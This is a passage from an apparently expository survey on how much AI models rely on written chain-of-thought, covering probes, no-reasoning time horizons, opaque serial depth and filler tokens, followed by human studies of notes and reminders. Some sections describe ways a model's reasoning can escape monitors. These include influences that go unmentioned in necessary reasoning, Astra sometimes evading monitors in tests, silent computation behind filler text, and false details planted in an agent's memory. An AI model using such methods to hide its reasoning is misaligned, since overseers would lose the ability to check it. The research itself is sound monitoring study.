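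A model's activations may hold more information than its words. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, the classifier ranked them correctly 95% of the time. A classifier using only the text was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect reasoning.

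This could be an internal judgement that the model never writes down. It could also reflect how hard the problem is, which would predict errors without the model judging anything. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors it predicted. Similarly, Jia and Mu could often predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow a planted error, but when they pushed the activations in the opposite direction, at most a quarter of the followed errors turned into right answers.

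### Directions for a driving model

A model's ability can also vary separately from its dependence on text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a model from the carmaker Li Auto that uses a camera image of an underground car park to decide which way to drive. In its usual form, the model describes the signs and lanes in writing, draws a conclusion and then gives its decision. The researchers scored the decisions with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong directions and missed ones.

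*Driving decisions with different reasoning*

| Reasoning before the decision | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None (separately trained version) | 73.49 |
| The model's own | 72.14 |
| The model's own, with directions reversed | 16.80 |
| A fixed text that always concludes "turn right" | 11.84 |

If we treat the first two rows as a withdrawal test, the reasoning contributes nothing, but in the corruption test it controls the decision almost completely. This matches the imaginary Agent B, which could manage without notes but followed them when they were wrong.

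The third row shows how closely the model followed the conclusion. The researchers left the description of the scene intact and swapped only words such as "left" and "right" in the directions. The text could mention a left-turn sign and then conclude that the car should turn right, and the model usually followed the conclusion. In Garcia's experiment, Qwen mostly did not adopt a wrong answer at the end of sound reasoning. One likely reason for the difference is that the conclusion and the decision always had the same direction in the driving model's training examples, so copying the conclusion would always have produced the correct decision.

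The written reasoning had much less influence on a second task, in which the model plotted a path to a target such as a parked car. With mismatched reasoning, the path's average distance from the correct one rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The reasoning gave a general direction but no coordinates, so the model still had to get the positions from the image.

The withdrawal half of the comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The score of 73.49 belongs to a version that Lin and colleagues trained without any reasoning, so it shows that a model of this design can learn to work without reasoning, but not that the version that normally reasons could stop. When the researchers replaced that version's reasoning with meaningless padding, the correct decision typically became about six times less likely. Padding is unfamiliar input and may do some harm by itself, but such a large drop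 suggests that this version had come to depend on its written reasoning.

A third version comes closer to a fair test. Lin and colleagues trained it on examples that put the reasoning before the decision half the time and the decision first the other half. With the same weights, it scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first, so it didn't need the reasoning. Padding also hurt it much less, making the correct decision about 1.4 times less likely. But the researchers planted mismatched reasoning only in the version that always reasons first, so they did not test whether a model that can do without its reasoning would still follow it to a wrong decision.

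## Answering without written reasoning

Gemma followed more planted errors on hard questions, which suggests that it relied more on its written reasoning for those questions. A withdrawal test checks this more directly by making the model answer immediately, which shows what it can work out in its layers alone.

Making a model answer immediately has become harder. Many commercial models reason in text that the user can't see, even when the user asks only for an answer. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), researchers turned reasoning down as far as possible in several such models. Two of them stopped using hidden reasoning completely, and GPT-6 Astra used it for only 0.3% of its answers on one set of questions. On the same set, Claude Opus 5.5 still reasoned before 22.8% of its answers, and Gemini 4 Argon rejected the setting. A withdrawal test on either of these last two models would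 partly compare answers given after some reasoning with answers given after more reasoning.

### Three minutes of human work

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarize a set of tests that they published in June as *Think Fast*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, in subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge, using software tools and detecting hidden messages. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote a prompt and restricted the output format so that the model could not write any reasoning before its answer.

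To compare such different questions, they converted difficulty into the time that a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. They had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of human ones. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

odds of success = (horizon ÷ working time)^s

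The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When the working time equals the horizon, the odds are 1, so the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 3 minutes and s is 0.5. On a question that takes a person 12 minutes, its odds are (3 ÷ 12)^0.5 = 0.5, which is a one-in-three chance of success.

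GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days. Unlike the model, the person is allowed to write things down, so three minutes of human work can include a lot of writing.

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without using human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model that reasons in writing, try each question eight times, and used the length of its shortest successful reasoning as the measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. The length at which models answered half the questions correctly doubled every 437 days, so the two measures agree fairly well.

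Models have improved faster with written reasoning. On software tasks, an earlier study found that the horizon with reasoning doubled every 182 days. If both trends held, the ratio between the two horizons would itself double about once a year, since

1 ÷ (1/182 − 1/373) ≈ 355 days

Models would then be getting better at working without notes, even as notes added more and more to what they can do. The figure is only a rough guide because the two trends come from different tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute the gap to most progress since GPT-4 having come from written reasoning.

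The researchers regard their horizons as a lower limit on what models can do without written reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length may do badly when it has to answer at once, and better prompts might improve its answers. On the other hand, some questions test recall of facts, which needs little reasoning of any kind.

### A model that outgrew the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's results on 37 of the same benchmarks. The model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

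*Correct answers without written reasoning*

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, which makes its horizon hard to calculate. It failed too few long questions, so the fitted curve was almost flat, with s at 0.276 and a horizon of 2.5 hours. On a question that takes a person 32 hours, the curve gives odds of (2.5 ÷ 32)^0.276 ≈ 0.49, or a 33% chance of success, which is hard to believe.

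The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with questions 2 to 96 hours long and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and they guess the true figure is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data shows that Astra would fail every question longer than two hours. The result also depends heavily on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, and other choices the researchers tried gave horizons from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

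The length of question that Astra gets right 80% of the time depends less on these assumptions. The estimates were between 1 and 2 minutes with or without the imaginary benchmarks, though each had a wide margin of error.

The plausible range for GPT-5.5's 3 minutes runs from under a minute to about an hour, which covers Astra's whole range, so Astra's 19 minutes doesn't show that it can do six times as much. The scores in the table are better evidence of progress because both models answered the same kinds of questions. They also show that the progress was uneven.

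*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a small, informal test that helps to explain the unevenness. The test uses newly invented questions that require several facts in a row, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. One question asks for a chemical element. The model has to identify the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions replace Belgrade with a clue that the model must first use to identify the city.

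*Correct answers with no reasoning tokens*

| Where the question starts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Each row adds one fact to recall. With 20 or 50 attempts per question, the small difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. The author estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for any of these questions. Astra usually failed the longest question, even though it often solves mathematics problems that take people much longer. Both the amount of work and the number of steps that depend on one another therefore seem to matter.

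### The longest silent calculation

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of how many dependent steps a model can perform before it produces a token, because one layer may do much more than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a stricter measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations on one or two numbers, such as addition or multiplication, between one readable point in the model's computation and the next. In an ordinary language model, every token is a readable point, so the count restarts with each token.

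Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time and count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The hidden units then apply the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero.

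*Steps in the small network*

| Part | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 27B, a real language model, the same method gives a depth of 11,662 at the maximum text length it accepts.

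These figures are upper bounds. The formal definition uses the shallowest reasonably sized set of operations that would give the same outputs, but there is no practical way to find it for a large network. The researchers can only count the steps in an arrangement they already have, and one with fewer steps may exist. Their software gave 14,856 steps for Gemma 3 27B, more than they had counted by hand for the same model, because it missed shortcuts they had found.

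The depth calculation uses only the model's design, so a network with random weights gets the same figure as a trained one, even though it can't answer anything. Great depth makes long silent reasoning possible, but training determines whether a model learns to do any.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and give an approximate formula for standard models:

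depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 40 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling d adds only 160 steps and doubling the text adds 40, while doubling the layers doubles the depth. Models can therefore grow much larger without becoming much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of openly available models has risen slowly in recent years.

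Astra's abilities are harder to reconcile with this. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors remained far behind Astra at answering without written reasoning, so depth alone is a poor predictor of this ability. Part of the difference may come from Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers press reports that Astra has a recurrent design, which sends information through some of the same layers more than once. The researcher behind the test with Belgrade's airport suggests that such loops give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would help most with chains of facts, but the design remains unconfirmed and nobody outside OpenAI has tested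 the idea on Astra.

### Counting to 300

Writing out reasoning gives a model both extra computation and stored results it can use later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the effect of the extra computation alone by giving models text that contained no reasoning. He had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 competition mathematics problems, most of them fairly easy, without writing anything first. It got 45% right, and 51% when he put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer.

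The numbers contained no information about the problem. Dots worked about as well, and so did 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. One reader suspected that the model tried harder because the prompt described the numbers as extra space for thinking. Greenblatt changed the description and found almost no difference.

Such text, called filler tokens, helps because a model computes activations for every token it reads. Each filler token gives it another place to work on the problem in parallel. But the experimenter chooses the filler in advance, so the model can't use it to pass a result from its top layer back to the bottom. Filler therefore lets an ordinary model do more calculations at once without making the longest chain of steps appreciably longer.

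Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Removing that reasoning therefore lowered its score by about 45 percentage points, and filler recovered about 6 of them, roughly an eighth. The rest of the benefit probably came from the content of the reasoning. The comparison is not exact, since the 300 numbers used as filler are much shorter than 12,000 tokens of reasoning, but adding much more filler often made models worse.

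Astra gained more from filler. Counting to 500 raised its score in competition mathematics by 12 points from a base of 77%. But the effect depends on the task. Counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about scheming.

Models seem to acquire this ability as a by-product of general training. Greenblatt found the first measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus, and models from before 2024 had shown none. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to teach the ability to Qwen3-235B through reinforcement learning. The model came to strongly favor particular filler, but the benefit did not last in later tests.

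Filler could be more useful to a model with loops. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) describes designs in which a model's shallower layers, when processing a later token, can use what its deeper layers computed for earlier tokens. The longest chain of steps the model can compute without writing them down then grows with every token, even if the tokens are filler. Such a model could write a page of filler while reasoning step by step in its activations.

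### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models feed the vector, or list of numbers, from their last layer straight back into the first instead of choosing a token. If nobody can read the vectors, the opaque serial depth is multiplied by the number of times the model does this. With a hundred such steps, the depth of the forty-layer model above would rise from 3,280 to 328,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that there is no fixed limit on the depth of an agent that saves vectors in a permanent store and later reads and updates them.

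The result depends heavily on whether people can read the vectors. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it up to 48 times, passing vectors from one draft to the next. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. To test which figure was more realistic, the researchers reduced each vector to the few tokens the model considered most likely. The model scored as well as before, and most of those tokens were guesses at nearby words of the final text, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth for this model.

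A model may also make little use of the vectors it reasons in. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a chess model reasoned in vectors before each move, and 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing the vectors with random noise or with one fixed vector didn't change its performance, and removing them hurt it slightly. Replacing them with zeros, however, cut legal moves to 9%. The model apparently needed the vectors to be nonzero but didn't use their content. This is one small study of a weak chess player, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

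### What necessary reasoning leaves out

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model can't reach an answer silently, it has to reason in the text, where a supervisor can read it. Earlier studies had found that models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answers, but those questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so the model could settle on an answer internally and then write a justification for it. When Emmons and colleagues set tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, usually another AI model that reads the text.

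Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, reply that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for the part the supervisor cares about. They distinguish four levels of necessity. The table uses the example of a model that diagnoses a patient and a supervisor who wants to know whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

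*Levels of necessity*

| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | It knows the diagnosis at once and justifies it afterwards |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It converts laboratory values in writing, then takes age into account silently |
| 2 | Taking age into account | Age tilts the written calculation and can't simply be added at the end |
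| 3 | Several steps in a row devoted mainly to age | It has to work through what the patient's age implies |

Bürger and colleagues count reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model has less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without it. They measured this chance by making the model begin its reply with "The final answer is:" and reading off the probability of each option.

In their main example, the small model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. The researchers deleted one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. They used this to calculate the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

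minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the fact

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% of the time without it, the fact influenced at least 10 ÷ 50 = 20% of the correct answers. The true share may be higher, because the fact may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never showed either influence. Another AI model read the reasoning and counted a fact only if Qwen had used it in an argument, so repeating the patient's sex at the start didn't count. The researchers checked samples of these judgements by hand and agreed with them.

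The percentages cover only cases in which deleting the fact lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Bürger and colleagues excluded smaller effects because they are hard to measure. The results show that a fact can have a large influence and still go unmentioned, but not how often this happens in general.

Someone who guessed blindly among ten conditions would be right 10% of the time, so a chance below the 1% criterion means that the model initially leaned strongly towards another diagnosis. It might have done better with a different prompt or with filler tokens. Even so, a model that favours a different diagnosis before it reasons can't be writing a justification for the one it eventually gives.

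The model might have reasoned about the laboratory values in writing and taken the patient's sex into account silently at the end, which would be Level 1. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the answer had settled. They then supplied the sex, left the reasoning unchanged and measured how far the answer shifted. The shift was about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the entry on thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore worked through the written reasoning, even though the words didn't reveal it, which puts these cases at Level 2 or higher.

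Emmons and colleagues may still be right about the tasks they set. Bürger and colleagues think those tasks very likely reached Level 3, where a model has to spend many steps on what the supervisor is looking for. They expect reasoning to become informative at that level if the number of steps is large enough, but they have not tested this. Their experiments covered harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights.

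The distinction matters for stronger models too. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When told in tests to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But even when a task needs a lot of reasoning, deciding to do it badly can take very little, and the Level 1 example shows how such a decision could stay out of the text. So a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out part of what produced that answer.

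## Taking away reminders that people trusted

People can prepare for losing a reminder, unlike a language model that suddenly has to answer without its written reasoning. They can keep the task in mind as a backup if they doubt the reminder (duplicative offloading), or stop trying to remember the task if they trust it (substitutive offloading). Experimenters test which strategy people use by promising a reminder and then withholding it.

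### A promise kept once, then broken

Dupre and Ball showed 320 students one string of letters after another and asked them to decide whether each was a real word. The students also had to remember four word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. If DUNE came up, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR.

Each student went through two sessions, with new word pairs in the second. The first part of each session was about 200 strings long and included none of the four target words. The researchers interrupted four times to ask whether the student was thinking about the main task, the word pairs or something else. The target words appeared in the second part, where students with reminders could see the pairs in yellow at the top of the screen.

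The researchers never mentioned reminders to one group. They promised the other two groups reminders for the first session and always showed them. Before the second session, they told one of these groups that reminders were certain to appear and the other that reminders had a 50% chance of appearing. They then showed reminders to both groups in one experiment and withheld them from both in another. Nobody chose whether to have reminders, so people's tendency to set too many could not affect the results.

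*Share of word pairs remembered in the second session*

| Promised chance of reminders | Experiment with reminders shown | Experiment with reminders withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 24% | 29% |
| 50% | 75% | 21% |
| 100% | 76% | 15% |

The first row shows roughly how much the results vary by chance, since nobody in that group saw a reminder in either experiment.

Accuracy fell by 61 percentage points, from 76% to 15%, when students were sure they would get a reminder but didn't. Students who never expected reminders got only 29% right, so about 47 of those points came from losing the reminder's help, not from trying less to remember. Students may have lost the other 14 points, or about half a word pair each, by counting on reminders.

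The evidence for this 14-point loss is weak. Its Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results, is 2.78. The results are 2.78 times as likely if the two groups really differ as they are if there is no difference. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a real difference at

2.78 ÷ (2.78 + 1) ≈ 74%

Researchers usually treat Bayes factors between 1 and 3 as inconclusive. The evidence that the 50% group did worse than the group without reminders is even weaker, with a Bayes factor of 0.54.

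### Fewer thoughts about the task

There is much stronger evidence that students who trusted their reminders thought less about the word pairs.

*Approximate share of interruptions at which students were thinking about the word pairs*

| Promised chance of reminders in the second session | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 29% | 41% |
| 50% | 22% | 31% |
| 100% | 22% | 15% |

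In the second session, the Bayes factor was over 1,000 for the difference between the first and last groups and about 110 for the difference between the 50% and 100% groups. Surprise could have affected the accuracy scores but not these answers, which the students gave before anyone withheld a reminder. Students who were sure they would get reminders were thinking about the main task at about three quarters of the interruptions, compared with half for the group without reminders, so they did not daydream more.

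It took both a promise and experience with reminders to produce this difference. In the first session, before students had seen a reminder, the groups did not differ reliably. Dupre and Ball had found the same in an earlier study with only one session. Experience alone can't explain the difference, because the 50% and 100% groups had identical first sessions and differed only in what the researchers told them before the second.

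Students who were certain they would have reminders thought about the pairs less than before, but the gap between the groups grew mostly because students without reminders thought about them more. They may have done so because they had missed about 70% of the pairs in the first session. The extra thinking did not raise their accuracy, although confusion with the old pairs could have hidden a benefit. It is therefore uncertain whether students who lost their reminders were less accurate because they had thought less about the pairs.

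### Why people do worse without their notes

The loss is much better established for lists of words. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), a review of studies that used such lists, concludes that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory alone.

One explanation is that people study less when they expect to have notes. *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) tested this in two experiments, with 90 and 110 people. Participants studied lists of 20 words at their own pace and typed each word into a file. They could consult the file when recalling the first three lists. They could not consult it for the fourth, but only half of them knew this before they started studying.

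*Studying and recalling the fourth list*

| | Experiment 1, expected the file | Experiment 1, expected no file | Experiment 2, expected the file | Experiment 2, expected no file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled | 24% | 47% | 26% | 43% |
| Change in study time per word since the third list (seconds) | −0.01 | +0.76 | −0.11 | +0.53 |
| Reported a memory strategy | 40% | 82% | 27% | 55% |

The warned participants spent longer studying, and more of them used strategies such as making up a sentence that linked several words. These changes explain only part of the difference in recall. In Kelly and Risko's analysis, the change in study time explained 21% of the difference in the first experiment and 27% in the second, while strategies explained 45% and 37%. Adding the two shares counts any overlap twice, but still leaves about a third of the difference unexplained.

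Effort may explain more than these measures captured, because everyone had to type every word, which set a minimum study time. On the other hand, participants described their strategies after the recall test, and those who had done badly may have been less inclined to say they had used one.

Another experiment suggests that effort can't be the whole explanation. *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people expected to see only the beginnings of the words during the test. When they didn't get this help, they recalled less than people who had expected none, although they seemed to have studied about as hard.

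People may also forget on purpose. In studies of directed forgetting, an experimenter tells people that they can forget something. Researchers have two main explanations for how people then forget it. They may stop rehearsing it, which is hard to distinguish from studying it less, or they may actively suppress what they have already learned.

*Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* found a further similarity between losing notes and directed forgetting. Forty students typed 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit. Those who wrongly expected to have their list during the test remembered fewer individual words and had poorer memory for the categories. Earlier studies had found that memory for a list's theme survived, but their lists were short and had only one theme, which people may notice without trying. The result doesn't show that people suppress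 what they write down, because studying less could also weaken memory for categories.

The remaining explanation concerns the moment of remembering. A student who trusts the yellow reminders may plan only to look at the top of the screen and act on what is there, so if no reminder appears, nothing prompts the student to respond to DUNE. The missing reminder may also distract the student. Kelly and Risko mention an experiment in which an unexpected sound made people less accurate on a memory task, and suggest that surprise at losing one's notes, or worry about the test, could do the same.

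Making remembering easier has not separated these explanations. Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments in which people only had to recognise the words they had studied, and unexpectedly losing the list did little harm. This is consistent with people mainly having trouble retrieving the words, since recognising a word takes less searching than recalling it. But it is also consistent with people having studied less, since deliberate study tends to help recognition less than recall.

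### Warning people about a test

If people remember less because they make less effort to learn, telling them that they will need the information later should help. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) tested this by having students use a tablet to copy 20 patterns, each made of 12 pictures of everyday objects. Half of the students had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to see the pattern. Afterwards, everyone tried to rebuild all 20 patterns from memory, choosing for each one from the 12 correct pictures and 12 new ones.

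The researchers ran three experiments with 172 students each. In the first, the students didn't know their memory would be tested. Those who could see the pattern without waiting looked at it more often and copied it more efficiently, but remembered less afterwards. Earlier research with patterns of coloured blocks had tested memory straight after copying. This experiment extends those findings to a test at the end of the whole session.

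In the second experiment, the researchers warned some students about the test. Students who looked at the patterns more often still tended to remember them less well, even if they had been warned. In the third, the researchers made some students rely on the pattern as much as possible instead of letting them choose how often to look. Those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the usual harm to memory.

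The last two results are hard to fully reconcile. Students had a reason to learn the patterns in both cases, but the warning offset nearly all of the harm only in the third experiment. Still, the third result shows that people can constantly use an external store and learn anyway. This counts against the idea that offloading itself damages memory, and supports the idea that people usually don't try to learn what they can look up.

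The finding could matter in practice because notes, while they are available, also seem to help most when people have to use them. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026), which combines the results of many experiments, found a larger benefit when people had to offload information than when they could choose whether to.

### Saving one file to learn another

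Trusting a store can also help people remember other things. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, had 20 students study two computer files, A and B, with ten words each. The students studied file A for 20 seconds, then either saved it or closed it without saving. If they saved it, they could study it again before a test on its words. They then studied file B for 20 seconds, counted backwards and recalled its words. Students recalled an average of 4.3 words from file B when they had saved file A, and 3.3 when they hadn't.

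The students probably recalled more of file B after saving file A because they stopped rehearsing file A once it was saved, or suppressed it, so it interfered less with file B. They can't have benefited from putting less effort into studying file A, because they didn't know whether they would save it until they had finished studying it.

In a third experiment, saving file A gave no benefit when the file was short. Scientific American reports that the short file held only two words, too few to interfere much with the next list.

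The benefit also depended on trust. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, the 48 students in the second experiment remembered file B equally well whether or not they had saved file A when saving was unreliable. The short break students got while clicking to save can't explain the benefit in the first experiment by helping them keep the two lists apart, because an unreliable save takes the same clicks.

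Reliability may also help settle a dispute about a better-known finding. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people remembered fewer facts when they believed a computer had saved them than when they believed it had erased them. The result became known as the Google effect because it suggested that people don't bother to remember what they can look up online.

The effect's reputation suffered when Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 studies and could not reproduce a result from the 2011 paper. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, the new result pointed in the same direction as the original, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 45% of the time. However, that attempt repeated the paper's first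 experiment, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers and did not test memory for saved facts.

*Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) tested whether this effect depends on people trusting that saving works. It reproduced the effect when a practice round had shown people that saving worked, but found no sign of it when practice had shown that saving was unreliable. A second experiment, using trivia on ten topics, found the effect again after reliable practice. Dupre and Ball's students likewise thought less about their word pairs only after they had seen the reminders work. An experiment that gives people no reason to trust the store may therefore find no effect, even if trusted stores do change what people remember.

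### When someone alters the notes

People who trust their notes may also fail to notice when the notes are wrong. Everyone in the first experiment by Risko and colleagues copied out the word that the researchers had secretly added to their list, but they may have thought their job was just to copy the list.

The third experiment therefore showed 120 students one word at a time and asked whether it had been in the original recording, letting them consult their typed lists. They accepted the added word 78% of the time and the original words 98% of the time. When the researchers then told them that a word might have been added and asked them to pick it out, about a quarter or fewer succeeded. A blind guess would have been right about 5% of the time.

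The added word did not stand out because none of the words on the list were related to one another. The plausible false details that Zou planted in an AI agent's conversations were hard to detect for a similar reason.

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, examined whether people catch more errors when they have less reason to rely on their lists. In the first two experiments, they added a word to each person's fourth list, told them about it, and then added another word to the fifth list without saying so. In the third experiment, they told half of the participants that their next list would not be available during the test, then gave it to them anyway with a word added.

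*Share of people who accepted the added word*

| Experiment | Usual trust in the list | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1: warned of earlier tampering (32 people) | 94% | 72% |
| 2: warned of earlier tampering (80 people) | 78% | 41% |
| 3: told that they would not have the list (80 people per group) | 66% | 44% |

The second experiment also had 80 people who received no warning. Their acceptance of added words fell only from 65% to 58%, so the warning probably caused most of the drop in the other group. The size of the warning's effect is uncertain because the warned group happened to accept more added words to begin with. The two groups differed by 17 percentage points on the fifth list, but their drops differed by 30 points.

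In all three experiments, people accepted at least 88% of the real words used for comparison, with or without a warning, so the warnings did not make them distrust everything on their lists. After a warning, they were better at telling the false word from the real ones, though many still accepted it. Even people who knew that the researchers had tampered with their previous list accepted the next false word 41% to 72% of the time.

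People could do this by studying the words harder, which would make a false one feel less familiar, or by checking the list more carefully during the test. The warning about tampering came before people studied the fifth list, so it could have led them to do either. The third experiment gives more support to the studying explanation, because people who expected to have no list had a strong reason to memorize the words and no particular reason to suspect an error. However, Pereira and colleagues point out that the unexpected return of the list might have made people suspicious.

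Notes and reminders can be missing or wrong, and the two risks call for different precautions. Someone who fears that a reminder won't appear needs to remember its contents, while someone who fears that a note is wrong may only need to remember enough to recognise the error, or where to check it. Dupre and Ball's students faced the risk of missing reminders, and Pereira's participants faced the risk of wrong notes in two of the experiments. The third experiment suggests that preparing for a missing list also offers some protection against a false one.

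People may still believe an undetected error in their notes after the notes are gone. Risko and colleagues later took the lists away and asked students which words had been on the final list. In the second experiment, students said yes to the added word 60% of the time, almost as often as to real words (66%), and to new words only 2.5% of the time. In the third, the figures were about 48% for the added word, 70% for real words and 4% for new words.

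Students had just seen the added word in their files but had never seen the new words, so words from the previous list are a fairer comparison. Students wrongly placed 40% of these on the final list in the second experiment and 35% in the third. They made this mistake more often with the added word in both experiments, but after a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made, chance could explain the difference. Seeing a false word in a trusted file may therefore mislead people largely by making the word familiar, so that they remember it but not where it came from.

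## Learning agents that find their way by visible trails

The people who lost their lists and reminders had known about these aids in advance, and many had typed the lists themselves. A much simpler learner may come to depend on marks in its surroundings without being told to use them. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) tested this with programs that learn by reinforcement to reach a goal on a grid. Unlike the language-model agents that save and fetch notes, these programs have no tool for writing anything down.

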